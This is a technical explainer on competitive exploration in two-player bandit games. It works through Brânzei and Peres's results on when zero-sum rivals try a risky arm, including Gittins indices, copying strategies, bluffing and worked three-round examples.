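# Competitive exploration in zero-sum bandit games: who wins the risky arm and why the loser's payoff matters

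## What is a bandit game between rivals, and what counts as winning?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly among several options, knows only partly how good each one is, and learns about an option by trying it. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing several machines with different odds has to decide which lever to pull next. Each pull may win money and also gives the gambler evidence about that machine. A gambler who always returns to the machine with the best record so far may never find a better one, but testing other machines means giving up winnings in the meantime. The statistician Herbert Robbins gave the problem its modern form in 1952. Clinical trials became a standard application because giving a patient a new drug is both an attempt to cure them and a test of the drug.

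In a bandit game, two or more players choose among the same machines. Each player can learn from what the others do and may also care about their results. The central model in this subject comes from *Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation* (Brânzei and Peres, 2019), which appeared at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2021. One of its motivating examples is a pair of firms in a saturated market, where each firm cares about how far it ends ahead of the other. If one firm tries something new and the other can watch and follow, it is not obvious which of them gains.

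### A safe arm and a risky arm

Brânzei and Peres work mainly with two options, or arms. The safe arm (L) succeeds with a probability p that both players know. The risky arm (R) succeeds with a fixed probability that is drawn at random before play starts and that neither player sees. Both players do know the prior distribution it is drawn from, which lists the possible values and how likely each one is. The prior has mean m and variance w (how widely the values spread around m), and the highest value it allows is M\*. A success gives a reward of 1 and a failure gives 0, so the expected reward from a pull equals the arm's success probability. A player explores by pulling the risky arm at least once.

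The usual example is the uniform prior, under which every success probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Here m is 1/2, w is 1/12 and M\* is 1. Suppose a player pulls the risky arm once and it succeeds. By Bayes' rule, the player multiplies the weight on each possible value by the probability of the observed result under that value, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. Higher values make a success more likely, so they gain weight. The density at each value x changes from 1 to 2x, and the mean rises to the integral of 2x² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. If the pull fails instead, the density becomes 2(1 − x) and the mean drops to 1/3. After s successes and f failures, the mean is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

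The first pull of the risky arm is equally likely to succeed, which raises the player's estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, or fail, which lowers it to 1/3, so on average the estimate doesn't change. The information is valuable only because the player can act differently after a success than after a failure. Suppose a lone player has two rounds and a safe arm with p = 0.55. Two safe pulls yield 1.10 in expectation. A risky first pull yields only 0.50 in expectation, but the player can then stay with the risky arm after a success (expecting 2/3) or switch to the safe arm after a failure (expecting 0.55), for a total of about 1.108, slightly more than two safe pulls.

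### The lone player's break-even point

Information is worth more when more rounds remain, because the player can use it more often. To keep the total reward of an endless game finite, theorists scale down later rewards using a discount factor β between 0 and 1. A reward in the next round counts β times as much as one now, a reward two rounds ahead β² times, and so on. Brânzei and Peres point out that β can also be read as the probability that the game continues after each round. At β = 0.9, an endless run of rounds is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 rounds at full value.

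The Gittins index, g, is the safe arm's success probability at which a lone player is indifferent between the two arms. The player should pull the risky arm when the safe arm's probability is below g and the safe arm when it is above g. Bradt, Johnson and Karlin first defined this quantity in 1956. In 1974, Gittins and Jones showed that a lone player with several independent risky arms does best by always pulling the one with the highest index. Scully and Terenin (2025) describe the method in *The Gittins Index* as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

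Any plan that starts on the risky arm and says when to quit has a ratio, which is the expected discounted reward earned before quitting divided by the expected discounted number of rounds spent on the arm. The index is the highest ratio that any plan can reach. For example, with a uniform prior and β = 0.9, a player could pull once, then stay forever after a success and leave forever after a failure. The first pull yields 0.5 on average. With probability 1/2 the player then stays for the equivalent of nine more full rounds at 2/3 each, which adds 3. The expected discounted time on the arm is 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 rounds, so the ratio is 3.5/5.5, or about 0.636. Even this crude plan beats any safe arm with p below 0.636.

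The best plan keeps the right to leave after an early success as well, and it raises the break-even point to 0.703. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, tabulates the index at β = 0.9 for players who have already seen some results:

| Results so far on the risky arm | Mean estimate | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.703 |
| one success | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| one failure | 0.333 | 0.500 |
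| one success, one failure | 0.500 | 0.635 |
| two successes, one failure | 0.600 | 0.707 |

The first and fourth rows have the same mean but different indices. A player who has seen one success and one failure expects the same reward from the next pull as a player who has seen nothing, but has less left to learn and so should accept a lower safe alternative. In the last row, a player with two successes and one failure should pull the risky arm again rather than a safe arm with p = 0.70, even though the risky arm's estimate is only 0.6. The information from the pull is valuable enough to make up the difference.

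The index exceeds the mean whenever the prior has any spread. Brânzei and Peres give a simple proof that g is at least m + βw/2, using a plan that returns to the risky arm at most once, and only after a success. For the uniform prior at β = 0.9, this bound is 0.5375, well below the true index of 0.703. As β approaches 1, the index rises to M\*. A lone player with almost unlimited patience will test the risky arm against nearly any safe arm it could conceivably beat, because a test sacrifices little compared with what the player can gain by using the result over a long future.

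A lone player who gives up on the risky arm never returns to it, because playing the safe arm produces no new evidence about the risky one. This is no longer true when there is a rival.

### The rules of the game

In each round, Alice and Bob choose an arm at the same time. Each collects the full reward from their own pull, even if both chose the same arm. By contrast, in another family of multiplayer bandits, designed to model radio channels, two players who pick the same arm interfere with each other and both get nothing.

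After each round a player sees their own reward and which arm the rival chose, but not the rival's reward. A player can still infer a good deal from the rival's choices. Suppose p = 0.65 and Bob sees Alice pull the risky arm twice in a row. If Alice is playing as a lone player would, the first pull must have succeeded, because the index after a failure is only 0.500. Alice may anticipate this inference and pull a less attractive arm for a round to mislead Bob.

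A player's utility is their own total discounted reward plus λ times their rival's. Self-interested players have λ = 0 and fully cooperative ones have λ = 1. Strict rivals have λ = −1, so each player's utility is their own total minus the other's. If Alice ends with 7 and Bob with 6, Alice's utility is 1 and Bob's is −1. The two utilities always sum to zero, so the game is called zero-sum. Reward that both players gain equally doesn't change either's utility, so neither benefits if the risky arm turns out to be very good and both move to it in the same round.

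A strategy in this game is a rule that picks an arm, possibly at random, after every possible history of both players' choices and the player's own rewards. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could raise their expected utility by changing their own strategy while the other's stays fixed. This zero-sum game also has a value, which is an expected margin. One player can guarantee at least that margin against any opponent, and the other can prevent it from growing larger.

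Brânzei and Peres's game has value zero because it is symmetric. If Alice had a strategy that guaranteed an expected margin of 0.1, Bob could use the same strategy to guarantee 0.1 himself, since he faces the same arms, prior and rules. But the two margins sum to zero, so they cannot both be positive. A player who plays optimally therefore has an expected margin of at least zero against any opponent.

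A cautious strategy can still lose on average. Suppose p = 0.6 and Bob always pulls the safe arm, whatever Alice does. At β = 0.9 his expected total is 6.0, while Alice can expect 6.2 by following the crude plan from the previous section. So "always play safe" is not an equilibrium strategy when p is below g, and a player who wants to stay on the safe arm needs a planned response in case the other explores. The game's value is zero at the start, but once only one player has explored, their positions differ and either may have the advantage in the rest of the game.

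Other models have the players move in turn. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025), two players choose between a safe and a risky arm, with player 1 always moving first, and each sees the other's choices but not the resulting payoffs. The paper describes the alternation as mostly a matter of convenience, and its players are not in a zero-sum contest. In a zero-sum game the order of moves would need more care, because the symmetry argument depends on the two players being interchangeable. If one always moved first, swapping their names would produce a different game, and its value might not be zero.

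### Three senses of winning

"Winning the risky arm" can mean coming to own it, as in a patent race. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) studies two players who compete for an indivisible prize, which goes to the first to reach the finishing line. *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2003) combines such a prize with uncertainty much like a bandit's. Two firms pursue an innovation that arrives at an unknown rate. Each starts with a private hint about how promising the project is, and afterwards sees only whether the other is still in the race. The first firm to succeed takes the whole prize, and the contest ends.

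In Brânzei and Peres's game, neither player can keep the other from using the risky arm, and a discovery made by one remains available to the other for the rest of play. In a race, the designer of the prize can decide what the runner-up receives, but in the zero-sum bandit the loser's payoff is always the negative of the winner's margin.

That leaves a higher total reward and better knowledge. Only total reward enters a player's utility, and knowledge counts indirectly, through its effect on later pulls. With a uniform prior and p = 0.65, a player who explores while the rival stays safe gives up 0.15 of expected margin in that round. The explorer then has an estimate of either 2/3 or 1/3 while the rival's is still 1/2, so the explorer knows more but is behind in expected reward. This lead in knowledge may not last long, since the explorer's next choice of arm can reveal the result. Whether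 one round of private knowledge makes up for the expected loss depends on p. The exploration threshold, the value of p above which players leave the risky arm alone, is lower for rivals than the lone player's g.

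## When does the player who explores first lose?

### The opening round

Suppose neither player has tried the risky arm yet and both are about to choose. The table gives Alice's expected lead over Bob from this round to the end of the game, assuming both play optimally afterwards. Bob's expected lead is the negative of Alice's.

| | Bob stays safe | Bob explores |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stays safe | 0 | −v |
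| Alice explores | v | 0 |

The zeros follow from the symmetry that also makes the value of the whole game zero. If both players choose the safe arm, neither learns anything and their positions remain symmetric. If both explore, each earns m on average and holds one private result, so their positions are still symmetric. The symmetry breaks only when one player explores alone, and v is that player's expected lead.

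The explorer earns m on average while the rival earns p, so when p is above m the explorer immediately falls behind by an expected p − m. The explorer then knows a result that the rival does not. This knowledge cannot have negative value in later rounds, because the explorer could always ignore it and play on as an equal. The value v is the sum of the initial loss and the value of the knowledge, so it is negative when the knowledge is worth less than p − m.

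If v is positive, Alice does better by exploring, whatever Bob does. She gets v instead of 0 if he plays safe, and 0 instead of −v if he explores. The same holds for Bob, so both explore. If v is negative, each player does better on the safe arm whatever the other does, so neither explores. In the endless discounted game, the players then learn nothing, so they face the same table in the next round and stay on the safe arm forever.

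Except in the borderline case v = 0, optimal play never starts with one player exploring and the other copying, so a player who explores alone and loses has made a mistake. Either both players try the risky arm at once and neither gains a lead, or both stay on the safe arm because each player's rival could punish them for exploring alone.

### Copying from one move behind

To find out when v is negative, Brânzei and Peres give Bob a simple strategy. He plays the safe arm until Alice pulls the risky arm for the first time, and plays it once more in the round after that. From then on he repeats whatever Alice did in the previous round, whether safe or risky. Write a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on for Alice's expected rewards in the rounds after her first exploration. The two players then earn, on average and before discounting:

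| Round | Alice, who explores first | Bob, who copies |
|---|---|---|
| first exploration | m | p |
| one round later | a₁ | p |
| two rounds later | a₂ | a₁ |
| three rounds later | a₃ | a₂ |

Bob plays safe for an extra round because he can learn nothing about the arm from Alice's first risky pull, which she chose before seeing any result. Her next move is the first that can depend on what she found. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, credit Richard Bellman with showing that a success always raises the Gittins index and a failure always lowers it. A lone player who thought the risky arm worth trying will therefore stay on it after a success. After a failure, with a uniform prior and β = 0.9, she will leave it if p is above one half. Bob benefits from the result one round late, without seeing Alice's rewards or having to interpret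 her moves.

With p = 0.6 in the same setting, the crude plan, which lets one pull decide between the arms for good, earns Alice 6.2 against a Bob who always stays safe and earns 6.0. If Bob copies her instead, she still earns 6.2, of which 5.7 comes after her first pull. Bob earns 0.6 in the exploring round, 0.54 in the next, and then 0.9 times Alice's 5.7, which is 5.13, for a total of 6.27. Both players earn more than the 6.0 they would have had by staying safe, but Bob finishes 0.07 ahead of Alice.

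### No plan of Alice's helps when p is high enough

Brânzei and Peres's proof covers every strategy Alice might use, including those that do better than the crude plan and those that try to mislead Bob. We count time from her first risky pull and let F be her expected discounted earnings after it. Her total is then m + F.

Bob earns p in the exploring round and βp in the next. After that he pulls the arm that Alice pulled one round earlier. The arm's hidden success probability is the same whoever pulls it, and every pull is a fresh draw, so his expected reward equals hers from the round before. It arrives one round later and so counts β times as much. His total is p + βp + βF. Subtracting it from Alice's gives her expected lead:

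lead = m − p(1 + β) + (1 − β)F

It remains to limit F. Bob only repeats Alice's own moves, so she learns nothing from watching him, and her total m + F cannot exceed what a lone player could earn. Suppose p is at most g. A lone player with a safe arm worth p cannot do better than one whose safe arm is worth g, and with a safe arm worth g, staying on it forever is already an optimal plan, worth g/(1 − β). Hence m + F is at most g/(1 − β), which means that (1 − β)F is at most g − (1 − β)m. Putting this into the formula for the lead, the m's partly cancel:

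lead ≤ mβ + g − p(1 + β)

If Alice waits k rounds before exploring, both players earn the same in the meantime, and the whole expression is multiplied by β to the power k. That shrinks the lead but cannot change its sign. The right-hand side is negative exactly when

p > (mβ + g)/(1 + β)

Above this value, either player expects to lose by exploring first. Optimal play never leaves a player behind on average, so no optimal strategy explores first. When p is above g, Bob can finish ahead of Alice on average without copying her. If he always plays the safe arm, she learns nothing from him, and exploring lowers her expected total below what the safe arm would have given her.

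This is Theorem 1 of Brânzei and Peres, which shows that competing players explore less than a lone player does. The bound is a weighted average of m and g, with weight β/(1 + β) on m and 1/(1 + β) on g. Since m is below g, so is the bound. For very patient players, it approaches the midpoint between m and g.

With a uniform prior and β = 0.9, the bound is (0.45 + 0.703)/1.9, or about 0.607, compared with 0.703 for a lone player. At p = 0.65, a lone player should try the risky arm, but a player who tries it against a rival falls behind by at least 0.08 in expectation, because 0.45 + 0.703 − 1.235 = −0.082.

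The proof also covers deceptive play by Alice. She might keep pulling the risky arm after a failure, hoping that Bob will follow her onto a bad arm. But she then takes the loss from the bad pull one round before Bob does, when it is discounted less. Or she might return to the safe arm after a success to hide the good news, but she then gives up the better reward for as long as she hides it. Brânzei and Peres compare their model to the games of incomplete information that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler analysed, in which a player may sacrifice reward to conceal what they know. Such sacrifices may help against some opponents, but none of them can raise Alice's lead above the bound against the copier.

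Theorem 1 proves only that exploration stops above the bound. The true threshold is above m but may be well below the bound.

### A fixed number of rounds

When the game has a known last round and no discounting, the comparison is even simpler. Bob copies as before. Alice earns m, a₁, a₂ and so on up to the final round, while Bob earns p, p, a₁, a₂ and so on, stopping one step short of Alice's last reward. Everything in the middle cancels:

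lead = m + (Alice's expected reward in the last round) − 2p

Alice's lead is her last reward minus p, less the p − m she gives up in the round when she explores. In a long game she plays a good arm for many rounds, but Bob also plays it in all but one of them.

When p is below M\*, the highest success probability the prior allows, the first explorer's last reward is at most M\* on average, so her lead is negative whenever p is above (m + M\*)/2. When p is above M\*, she should finish on the safe arm, and her lead is at most m − p, which is also negative. If she first explores in the last round, she loses p − m. This is Brânzei and Peres's Theorem 6, and the bound doesn't depend on how long the game lasts.

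For any p below M\*, a lone player will explore if the horizon is long enough, a result that goes back to Bradt, Johnson and Karlin in 1956. Brânzei and Peres prove it by comparing two growth rates. Some learning rules have a total shortfall, relative to always pulling the better arm, that grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. Since p is below M\*, the better of the two arms yields more than p on average, so the gain from finding it grows in proportion to the number of rounds and eventually exceeds the shortfall.

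*Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) calculates that, with a uniform prior and 80 undiscounted rounds left, a lone player should try the risky arm if the safe arm is worth less than 0.856. Under Theorem 6, the threshold for rivals is 0.75, whether the game has 80 rounds or a million. With a million rounds, the lone player's threshold would be close to 1.

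### A sharper bound for the uniform prior

The 0.75 is still generous to Alice because it allows her last reward to equal M\*, as though the risky arm were certain to be perfect. She doesn't know in advance how good that arm is, so at best she will have learned by the end which arm is better and be pulling it.

Under a uniform prior it's easy to work out what that is worth. With probability p the risky arm is worse than the safe one, and she ends on the safe arm, earning p. With probability 1 − p the risky arm is better, and its average value is then halfway between p and 1. The two cases together give p² + (1 − p)(1 + p)/2, which simplifies to (1 + p²)/2. Putting this in place of her last reward:

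lead ≤ 1/2 + (1 + p²)/2 − 2p = 1 − 2p + p²/2

This is negative when p exceeds 2 − √2, or about 0.586. Brânzei and Peres prove the bound for discounted play as β approaches 1. In that limit, the lone player's break-even point approaches M\*, which is 1 here.

At p = 0.7, a player who knows which arm is better earns 0.745 per round on average, 0.045 more than the safe arm gives. A patient lone player gains that 0.045 round after round, so the 0.2 lost on the first test and the losses on any further tests are small by comparison. Against a copier, Alice loses the same 0.2 on her first pull, but Bob soon gains the 0.045 every round as well. She has that gain to herself for only one round, so she ends about 0.155 behind even if she learns the truth perfectly.

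The same substitution also works for a fixed β. No reward after the first pull can average more than (1 + p²)/2, so (1 − β)F is at most β(1 + p²)/2. The lead is therefore negative for any p above √(1 + β)/(1 + √(1 + β)). This threshold rises with β but never exceeds 2 − √2, so under a uniform prior rivals won't explore when p is above 0.586, however patient they are. The table compares the threshold with the more general bound. The lone player's index at β = 0.99 comes from Villar, Bowden and Wason.

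| Discount factor | Lone player explores up to | Rivals: bound from Theorem 1 | Rivals: bound using the uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.703 | 0.607 | 0.580 |
| 0.99 | 0.870 | 0.686 | 0.585 |
| approaching 1 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.586 |

Theorem 1 does not settle the earlier example with p = 0.6 and β = 0.9, because 0.6 is just below the threshold of 0.607. The sharper bound in the last column shows that Alice loses by at least 0.028 in this case, however she plays.

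The table also shows that patience affects the two kinds of player differently. Chakravorty and Mahajan report a proof by F. P. Kelly that the Gittins index never falls as β rises, so more patience never makes a lone player more cautious. Brânzei and Peres list as an open question whether the rivals' exact threshold always rises with β. The bounds in the table rise, but that doesn't prove that the threshold does.

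### A three-round game worked in full

A short game can be solved exactly. The example here has a uniform prior, no discounting, and a safe arm with p between 1/2 and 2/3.

In a two-round game, Alice explores in round one and earns 1/2 on average. In round two she repeats the risky arm after a success, for an expected 2/3, and takes the safe arm after a failure, so she earns 1/3 + p/2 on average. Her expected total is 5/6 + p/2. Bob sees her explore but doesn't know the result when he makes his last choice, so he stays safe and earns 2p. They tie when 5/6 + p/2 = 2p, at p = 5/9. A lone player choosing between exploring and taking the safe arm twice compares the same totals, so the threshold is the same. Competition doesn't change it because the game ends before Bob can use Alice's result.

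With three rounds, Bob gets one chance to copy Alice. He plays safe twice and then copies her second move. Alice again repeats the risky arm only after a success. With probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, she succeeds twice, which raises her estimate to 3/4, so she stays on the risky arm for the last round. With probability 1/6, she succeeds and then fails, which brings her estimate back to 1/2, so she finishes on the safe arm. If her first pull fails, she plays safe in both remaining rounds. Her expected reward in the last round is 1/4 + 2p/3.

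| Round | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | p |
| 2 | 1/3 + p/2 | p |
| 3 | 1/4 + 2p/3 | 1/3 + p/2 |
| Total | 13/12 + 7p/6 | 1/3 + 5p/2 |

Alice's lead is 3/4 − 4p/3, which is zero at p = 9/16, or 0.5625. A lone player would expect 13/12 + 7p/6 from exploring and 3p from the safe arm, and so would explore up to p = 13/22, about 0.591.

At p = 0.57, between the two thresholds, three safe pulls yield 1.710. Exploring gives Alice about 1.748, so it would be the right choice if she were playing alone. But it gives Bob about 1.758, so she ends about 0.01 behind.

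The threshold is exactly 9/16 only if neither player can do better by changing course after Alice's first pull. If Bob explored in round two instead of waiting, he would give up p − 1/2 in that round and learn something of his own. But Alice's lead would be 1/3 − p/2, which is larger than her lead if he waits, 3/4 − 4p/3, for every p above 1/2. At p = 9/16 she would be ahead by 0.052 instead of level.

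Alice could hide a success by playing safe in round two, so that Bob copies the safe move in round three while she returns to the risky arm. From round two on, this gives her a lead of 2/3 − p, compared with 1/2 − 2p/3 if she openly stays on the risky arm. Hiding is worse whenever p is above 1/2. At p = 9/16, for example, hiding gives her a lead of 0.104 and staying gives her 0.125.

She might also bluff after a failure by pulling the risky arm again. Her expected reward in round two is then 1/3, so she loses p − 1/3 to Bob. In round three he copies her and pulls the risky arm while she returns to the safe one, and she wins back the same amount. The bluff breaks even without discounting and loses with any discounting, so neither player can improve on the totals in the table. When p is above 9/16, both players pull the safe arm in all three rounds, because the thresholds with two rounds left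 (5/9) and one round left (1/2) are lower.

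## Why do rivals explore at all if their discoveries can be copied?

The copying argument shows when rivals leave the risky arm alone, but it doesn't prove that they ever explore. If rivals can see each other's results, they ignore the value of information and pull the arm with the higher mean. One might expect this, since the explorer gives up payoff to run the test and the other player soon shares the benefit.

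### When both players see every result

Suppose each player sees the other's rewards as well as the other's choices. After every round, Alice and Bob have the same evidence about the risky arm, no matter who pulled it. The rest of the game is symmetric and has value zero, so exploring now gives neither an advantage later, and only the difference between this round's two rewards matters. As Brânzei and Peres remark, the optimal strategy is then to pull the arm with the higher current mean in every round, which economists call myopic play.

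With a uniform prior on the risky arm and a safe arm worth p = 0.51, rivals who see each other's results never try the risky arm, although a lone player with discount factor β = 0.9 would try it even if the safe arm were worth 0.70. Testing it lowers Alice's expected payoff that round by 0.01, and if the test succeeds, Bob joins her on the risky arm in the next round.

### What one round of privacy is worth

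When results are private, Alice has one round in which only she can act on what she found.

The value of this head start depends on how far one result moves her estimate. By Bayes' rule, a success raises it from m to m + w/m, and a failure lowers it to m − w/(1 − m). With a uniform prior, the estimate becomes 2/3 after a success and 1/3 after a failure. Suppose Alice has explored alone in round one. The table shows her expected gain on Bob in round two only, for two of her plans and two of his replies.

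| Alice's plan for round two | Bob stays safe | Bob explores |
|---|---|---|
| risky arm only after a success | w − m(p − m) | w + (1 − m)(p − m) |
| risky arm whatever happened | −(p − m) | 0 |

The second plan, repeating the risky arm whatever happened, makes no use of what Alice has learned, but it keeps Bob from learning it. If she always followed the first plan, Bob could explore in round two. After a failure, her move to the safe arm would reveal her result, and Bob would have two results to her one. If she follows the second plan and Bob explores in round two, she has two results and he has only his own.

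Brânzei and Peres prove their Theorem 2 by having Alice choose between these plans with a fair coin toss. If Bob explores in round two, she may enter round three knowing more or less than he does, and in their proof the two possibilities at worst cancel out. Her gain in round two is then the average of the right-hand column. Discounting that gain and subtracting the p − m she gave up in round one leaves her a lead of at least βw/2 − (p − m). They give the same minimum if Bob stays safe, and conclude that both players explore in the first round whenever p is below m + βw/2.

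The figure for a safe Bob is too high, because the printed calculation contains a sign error. The average of the left-hand column is w/2 − (1 + m)(p − m)/2, so the lead Alice can count on is smaller than βw/2 − (p − m). With this corrected, the argument shows that both players explore when

p < m + βw/(2 + β(1 + m))

For a uniform prior and very patient players, this is 0.524 instead of 0.542.

The cancelling step also needs more justification. Brânzei and Peres treat the case where Bob knows two results and Alice one as the mirror image of the case where Alice knows two and Bob one. But when Bob is ahead, one of his two results is Alice's own, whereas when Alice is ahead, she has never seen Bob's single result. They don't explain why this difference can be ignored, so the threshold for general priors is less well supported than the one for the uniform prior, which needs neither step.

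### The uniform prior

For the uniform prior, Brânzei and Peres give Alice a deterministic strategy. She pulls the risky arm in round one, then pulls it again in round two if it succeeded or switches to the safe arm if it failed. After that, her play depends on what Bob did in round two.

If Bob stayed safe in round two, Alice earned 1/2 and then 1/3 + p/2 on average, while Bob earned p twice. From round three on, she knows at least as much as he does and can at least hold her ground. For very patient players, her lead is therefore at least

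1/2 + 1/3 + p/2 − 2p = 5/6 − 3p/2

which is positive when p is below 5/9, or about 0.556. This is the same threshold as in the two-round game, and for the same reason. At p = 5/9, exploring costs 0.056 on average. Using the result for one round while Bob stays safe is worth half of 2/3 − 5/9, which is also 0.056. So below 5/9, Alice recovers the whole cost before Bob can respond.

If Bob explored in round two, what happens next depends on Alice's first result. After a success, both players know about it and each has one further private result, so they are level. After a failure, Bob is better informed, and Alice becomes the copier. She plays safe in round three and from then on repeats Bob's previous move. For very patient players, this leaves her behind by Bob's average reward per round minus p. Bob cannot average more than he would by always knowing which arm is better, which after one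 failure is worth 1/3 + p² − p³/3. (The printed proof omits the p² at this step, but the final result includes it.) Alice is in this position half the time, so her lead in total is at least

(1/2 − p) + (p/2 − 1/6) + (p − 1/3 − p² + p³/3)/2 = 1/6 − p²/2 + p³/6

This stays positive until p reaches about 0.65, so only the case where Bob stays safe limits the result. When p is below 5/9, exploring puts Alice ahead whatever Bob does, so both players explore. The next table combines these minimum leads with the maximum from the copying argument, for very patient players.

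| Safe arm, p | Lone explorer's lead is at least | and at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 0.530 | 0.038 | 0.080 |
| 0.556 (5/9) | 0 | 0.043 |
| 0.570 | −0.022 | 0.022 |
| 0.586 (2 − √2) | −0.045 | 0 |

Between 5/9 and 2 − √2, neither argument shows whether rivals explore. The leads are tiny relative to the length of the game. Even when the two arms have equal means, exploring alone is worth at most an eighth of one success, because Bob shares in nearly all the later gains.

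The same two cases work at any fixed discount factor β, and the case in which Bob stays safe is again the binding one. Both players explore when p is below (3 + 2β)/(6 + 3β). At β = 0.9, this bound is just under 0.552, while the copying argument rules out exploration above 0.580. The rivals' exact threshold is uncertain, but a lone player would explore up to 0.703, so most of the difference between the two thresholds is certain.

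Brânzei and Peres also leave open what the equilibria are when each player learns the other's rewards after a delay of k rounds, a case between public and private results.

### Does it pay to hide a result?

Since Bob learns from Alice's moves, she might do better to disguise them. In Aumann and Maschler's repeated games, only one player knows which game the two are playing. The other sees the moves but not the payoffs.

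An informed player can sometimes do better over a long game by ignoring what they know, because using it can reveal it to the opponent. Suppose a fair coin picks one of two games, and only the informed player knows which. In game A, the informed player wins 1 if they choose Top while the opponent chooses Left. In game B, they win 1 if they choose Bottom while the opponent chooses Right. Every other combination scores 0, and the opponent loses whatever the informed player wins. If the informed player always chooses the row that can win, the opponent learns from the first move which game it is and then picks the column where the informed player wins nothing. If the informed player instead tosses a coin every round to choose a row, the opponent learns nothing and the informed player wins a quarter of the rounds on average.

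Suppose the opponent gives probability q to game A. In the example, the informed player can then secure q(1 − q) per round without using their knowledge. Pahl (2023), in *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-Sum Games*, restates Aumann and Maschler's general result that the value of the long game is the smallest concave function of q that never falls below the amount secured this way. The curve q(1 − q) is already concave, so the informed player should reveal nothing. If the payoff of the winning combinations changes from 1 to −1, the curve becomes −q(1 − q). The smallest concave function above it is zero, which the informed player secures by openly avoiding the row that can lose.

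Pahl studies an informed player with two opponents who watch each other's games. In his example, the United States may want to hide the size of its arsenal from Russia while showing it to Iran. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) shows that when payoffs depend only on long-run play, the informed player can secure the most by revealing information just once, at the start, and never using it again.

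These results don't carry over directly to the bandit game. One round of secret knowledge has no effect on a long-run average, but it can decide who finishes ahead in the zero-sum bandit. Bob's choices also never lower Alice's reward from an arm, so she doesn't need secrecy to keep a good arm productive. Secrecy can only delay him, and she has to pull the worse arm to get that delay.

In the three-round game with a uniform prior, suppose Alice has explored alone and p is between 1/2 and 2/3. If she plays openly, repeating the risky arm only after a success, she can count on a lead of 3/4 − 4p/3, which is positive when p is below 9/16.

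She could hide a success by playing safe in round two whatever happened in round one. If Bob also plays safe, her lead is 5/6 − 3p/2, which is positive only when p is below 5/9. But when p is below 5/9, Bob does better by exploring in round two while she plays safe. Each then has one result when the last round begins, and each has given up p − 1/2 to get it, so her lead is zero.

Or she could hide a failure by pulling the risky arm again whatever the first result. If Bob copies her blindly, this does no better than open play. But in equilibrium Bob knows he can learn nothing from her second pull, so he can ignore it and stay with the safe arm. Her lead is then 5/4 − 7p/3, which is positive only when p is below 15/28, or about 0.536. If he explores in round two instead, her lead is 5/12 − 5p/6, which is negative for every p above 1/2.

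At p = 0.54, Alice can therefore guarantee a lead of 0.030 by playing openly. Against Bob's best reply, hiding successes gives her no lead, and hiding failures leaves her 0.033 behind. Choosing randomly among these plans doesn't help, because Bob can copy her and limit her lead to 3/4 − 4p/3, or 0.030, whichever plan she uses. An occasional bluff might still be worthwhile in a game with more rounds.

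### One threshold or several?

Brânzei and Peres define two thresholds for strict rivals. Both players explore at once in every optimal play below the lower threshold, and nobody explores in any equilibrium above the upper one. They conjecture that the two thresholds are equal.

Whether rivals explore depends on the sign of v, the expected lead of a player who explores alone in the opening round, so the two thresholds are equal if v changes sign only once as p rises. If it changed sign more often, rivals would stop exploring as the safe arm improved, then start again as it improved further. The conjecture that this never happens needs a proof because a higher p increases the payoff a player gives up by testing the risky arm, but also changes the value of the result and when a player should act on it. In the three-round game, v is linear in p and crosses zero once. With a uniform prior and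 very patient players, any extra crossings would have to lie between 5/9 and 2 − √2. The general conjecture still seems to be open.

Brânzei and Peres also ask whether optimal play ever requires players to randomise. The coin toss in the proof of Theorem 2 doesn't answer this, because it only guarantees a minimum lead, and a plan without one might do as well or better.

The closest later result concerns self-interested players who take turns. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, a single success proves that the risky arm is good. The paper considers only equilibria in which nobody believes that a player who has had a success would go back to the safe arm. For some starting beliefs, no such equilibrium exists without randomising. If the first player is expected to stop after a failure, the second player takes another pull as proof of success and starts pulling too. Contrary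 to that expectation, a first player who has failed but is still fairly hopeful then gains by pulling again, because this draws the second player into an experiment that both can learn from.

Strict rivals lack this motive because Alice doesn't want Bob to run a useful experiment. She gains from a bluff only if he loses more by following her than she lost by making it. The result for self-interested players therefore doesn't settle the question for strict rivals.

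## How much does it matter whether a player cares about the rival's payoff?

When Alice tests the risky arm and Bob copies her, both can earn more than they would from the safe arm. If Alice is a strict rival, she may still refuse to test it, because Bob's gain counts against her. Varying λ, the weight on the rival's payoff, while keeping the arms the same shows how much of her reluctance comes from rivalry.

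### The three-round game at every λ

Take the three-round game again, with a uniform prior, no discounting and a safe arm with p between 1/2 and 2/3. If Alice explores in round one and Bob copies her, she earns 13/12 + 7p/6 on average and he earns 1/3 + 5p/2. If both stay safe, each earns 3p. Exploring therefore changes her own total by 13/12 − 11p/6 and his by 1/3 − p/2, and her utility changes by

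13/12 − 11p/6 + λ(1/3 − p/2)

This is positive when

p < (13 + 4λ)/(22 + 6λ)

The formula is worked out here from the totals above and does not appear in Brânzei and Peres.

| Weight on the rival's payoff, λ | Alice explores when p is below |
|---|---|
| −1 (zero-sum) | 9/16 = 0.563 |
| −0.5 | 11/19 = 0.579 |
| 0 (self-interested) | 13/22 = 0.591 |
| 0.5 | 3/5 = 0.600 |
| 1 (fully cooperative) | 17/28 = 0.607 |

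Bob's gain, 1/3 − p/2, is positive for every p below 2/3, so a higher λ makes exploring more attractive throughout that range. At p = 0.575, Alice gains about 0.029 by exploring instead of staying safe, and Bob gains about 0.046. A self-interested Alice would therefore explore, but a zero-sum Alice would stay safe because Bob would gain about 0.017 more than she would.

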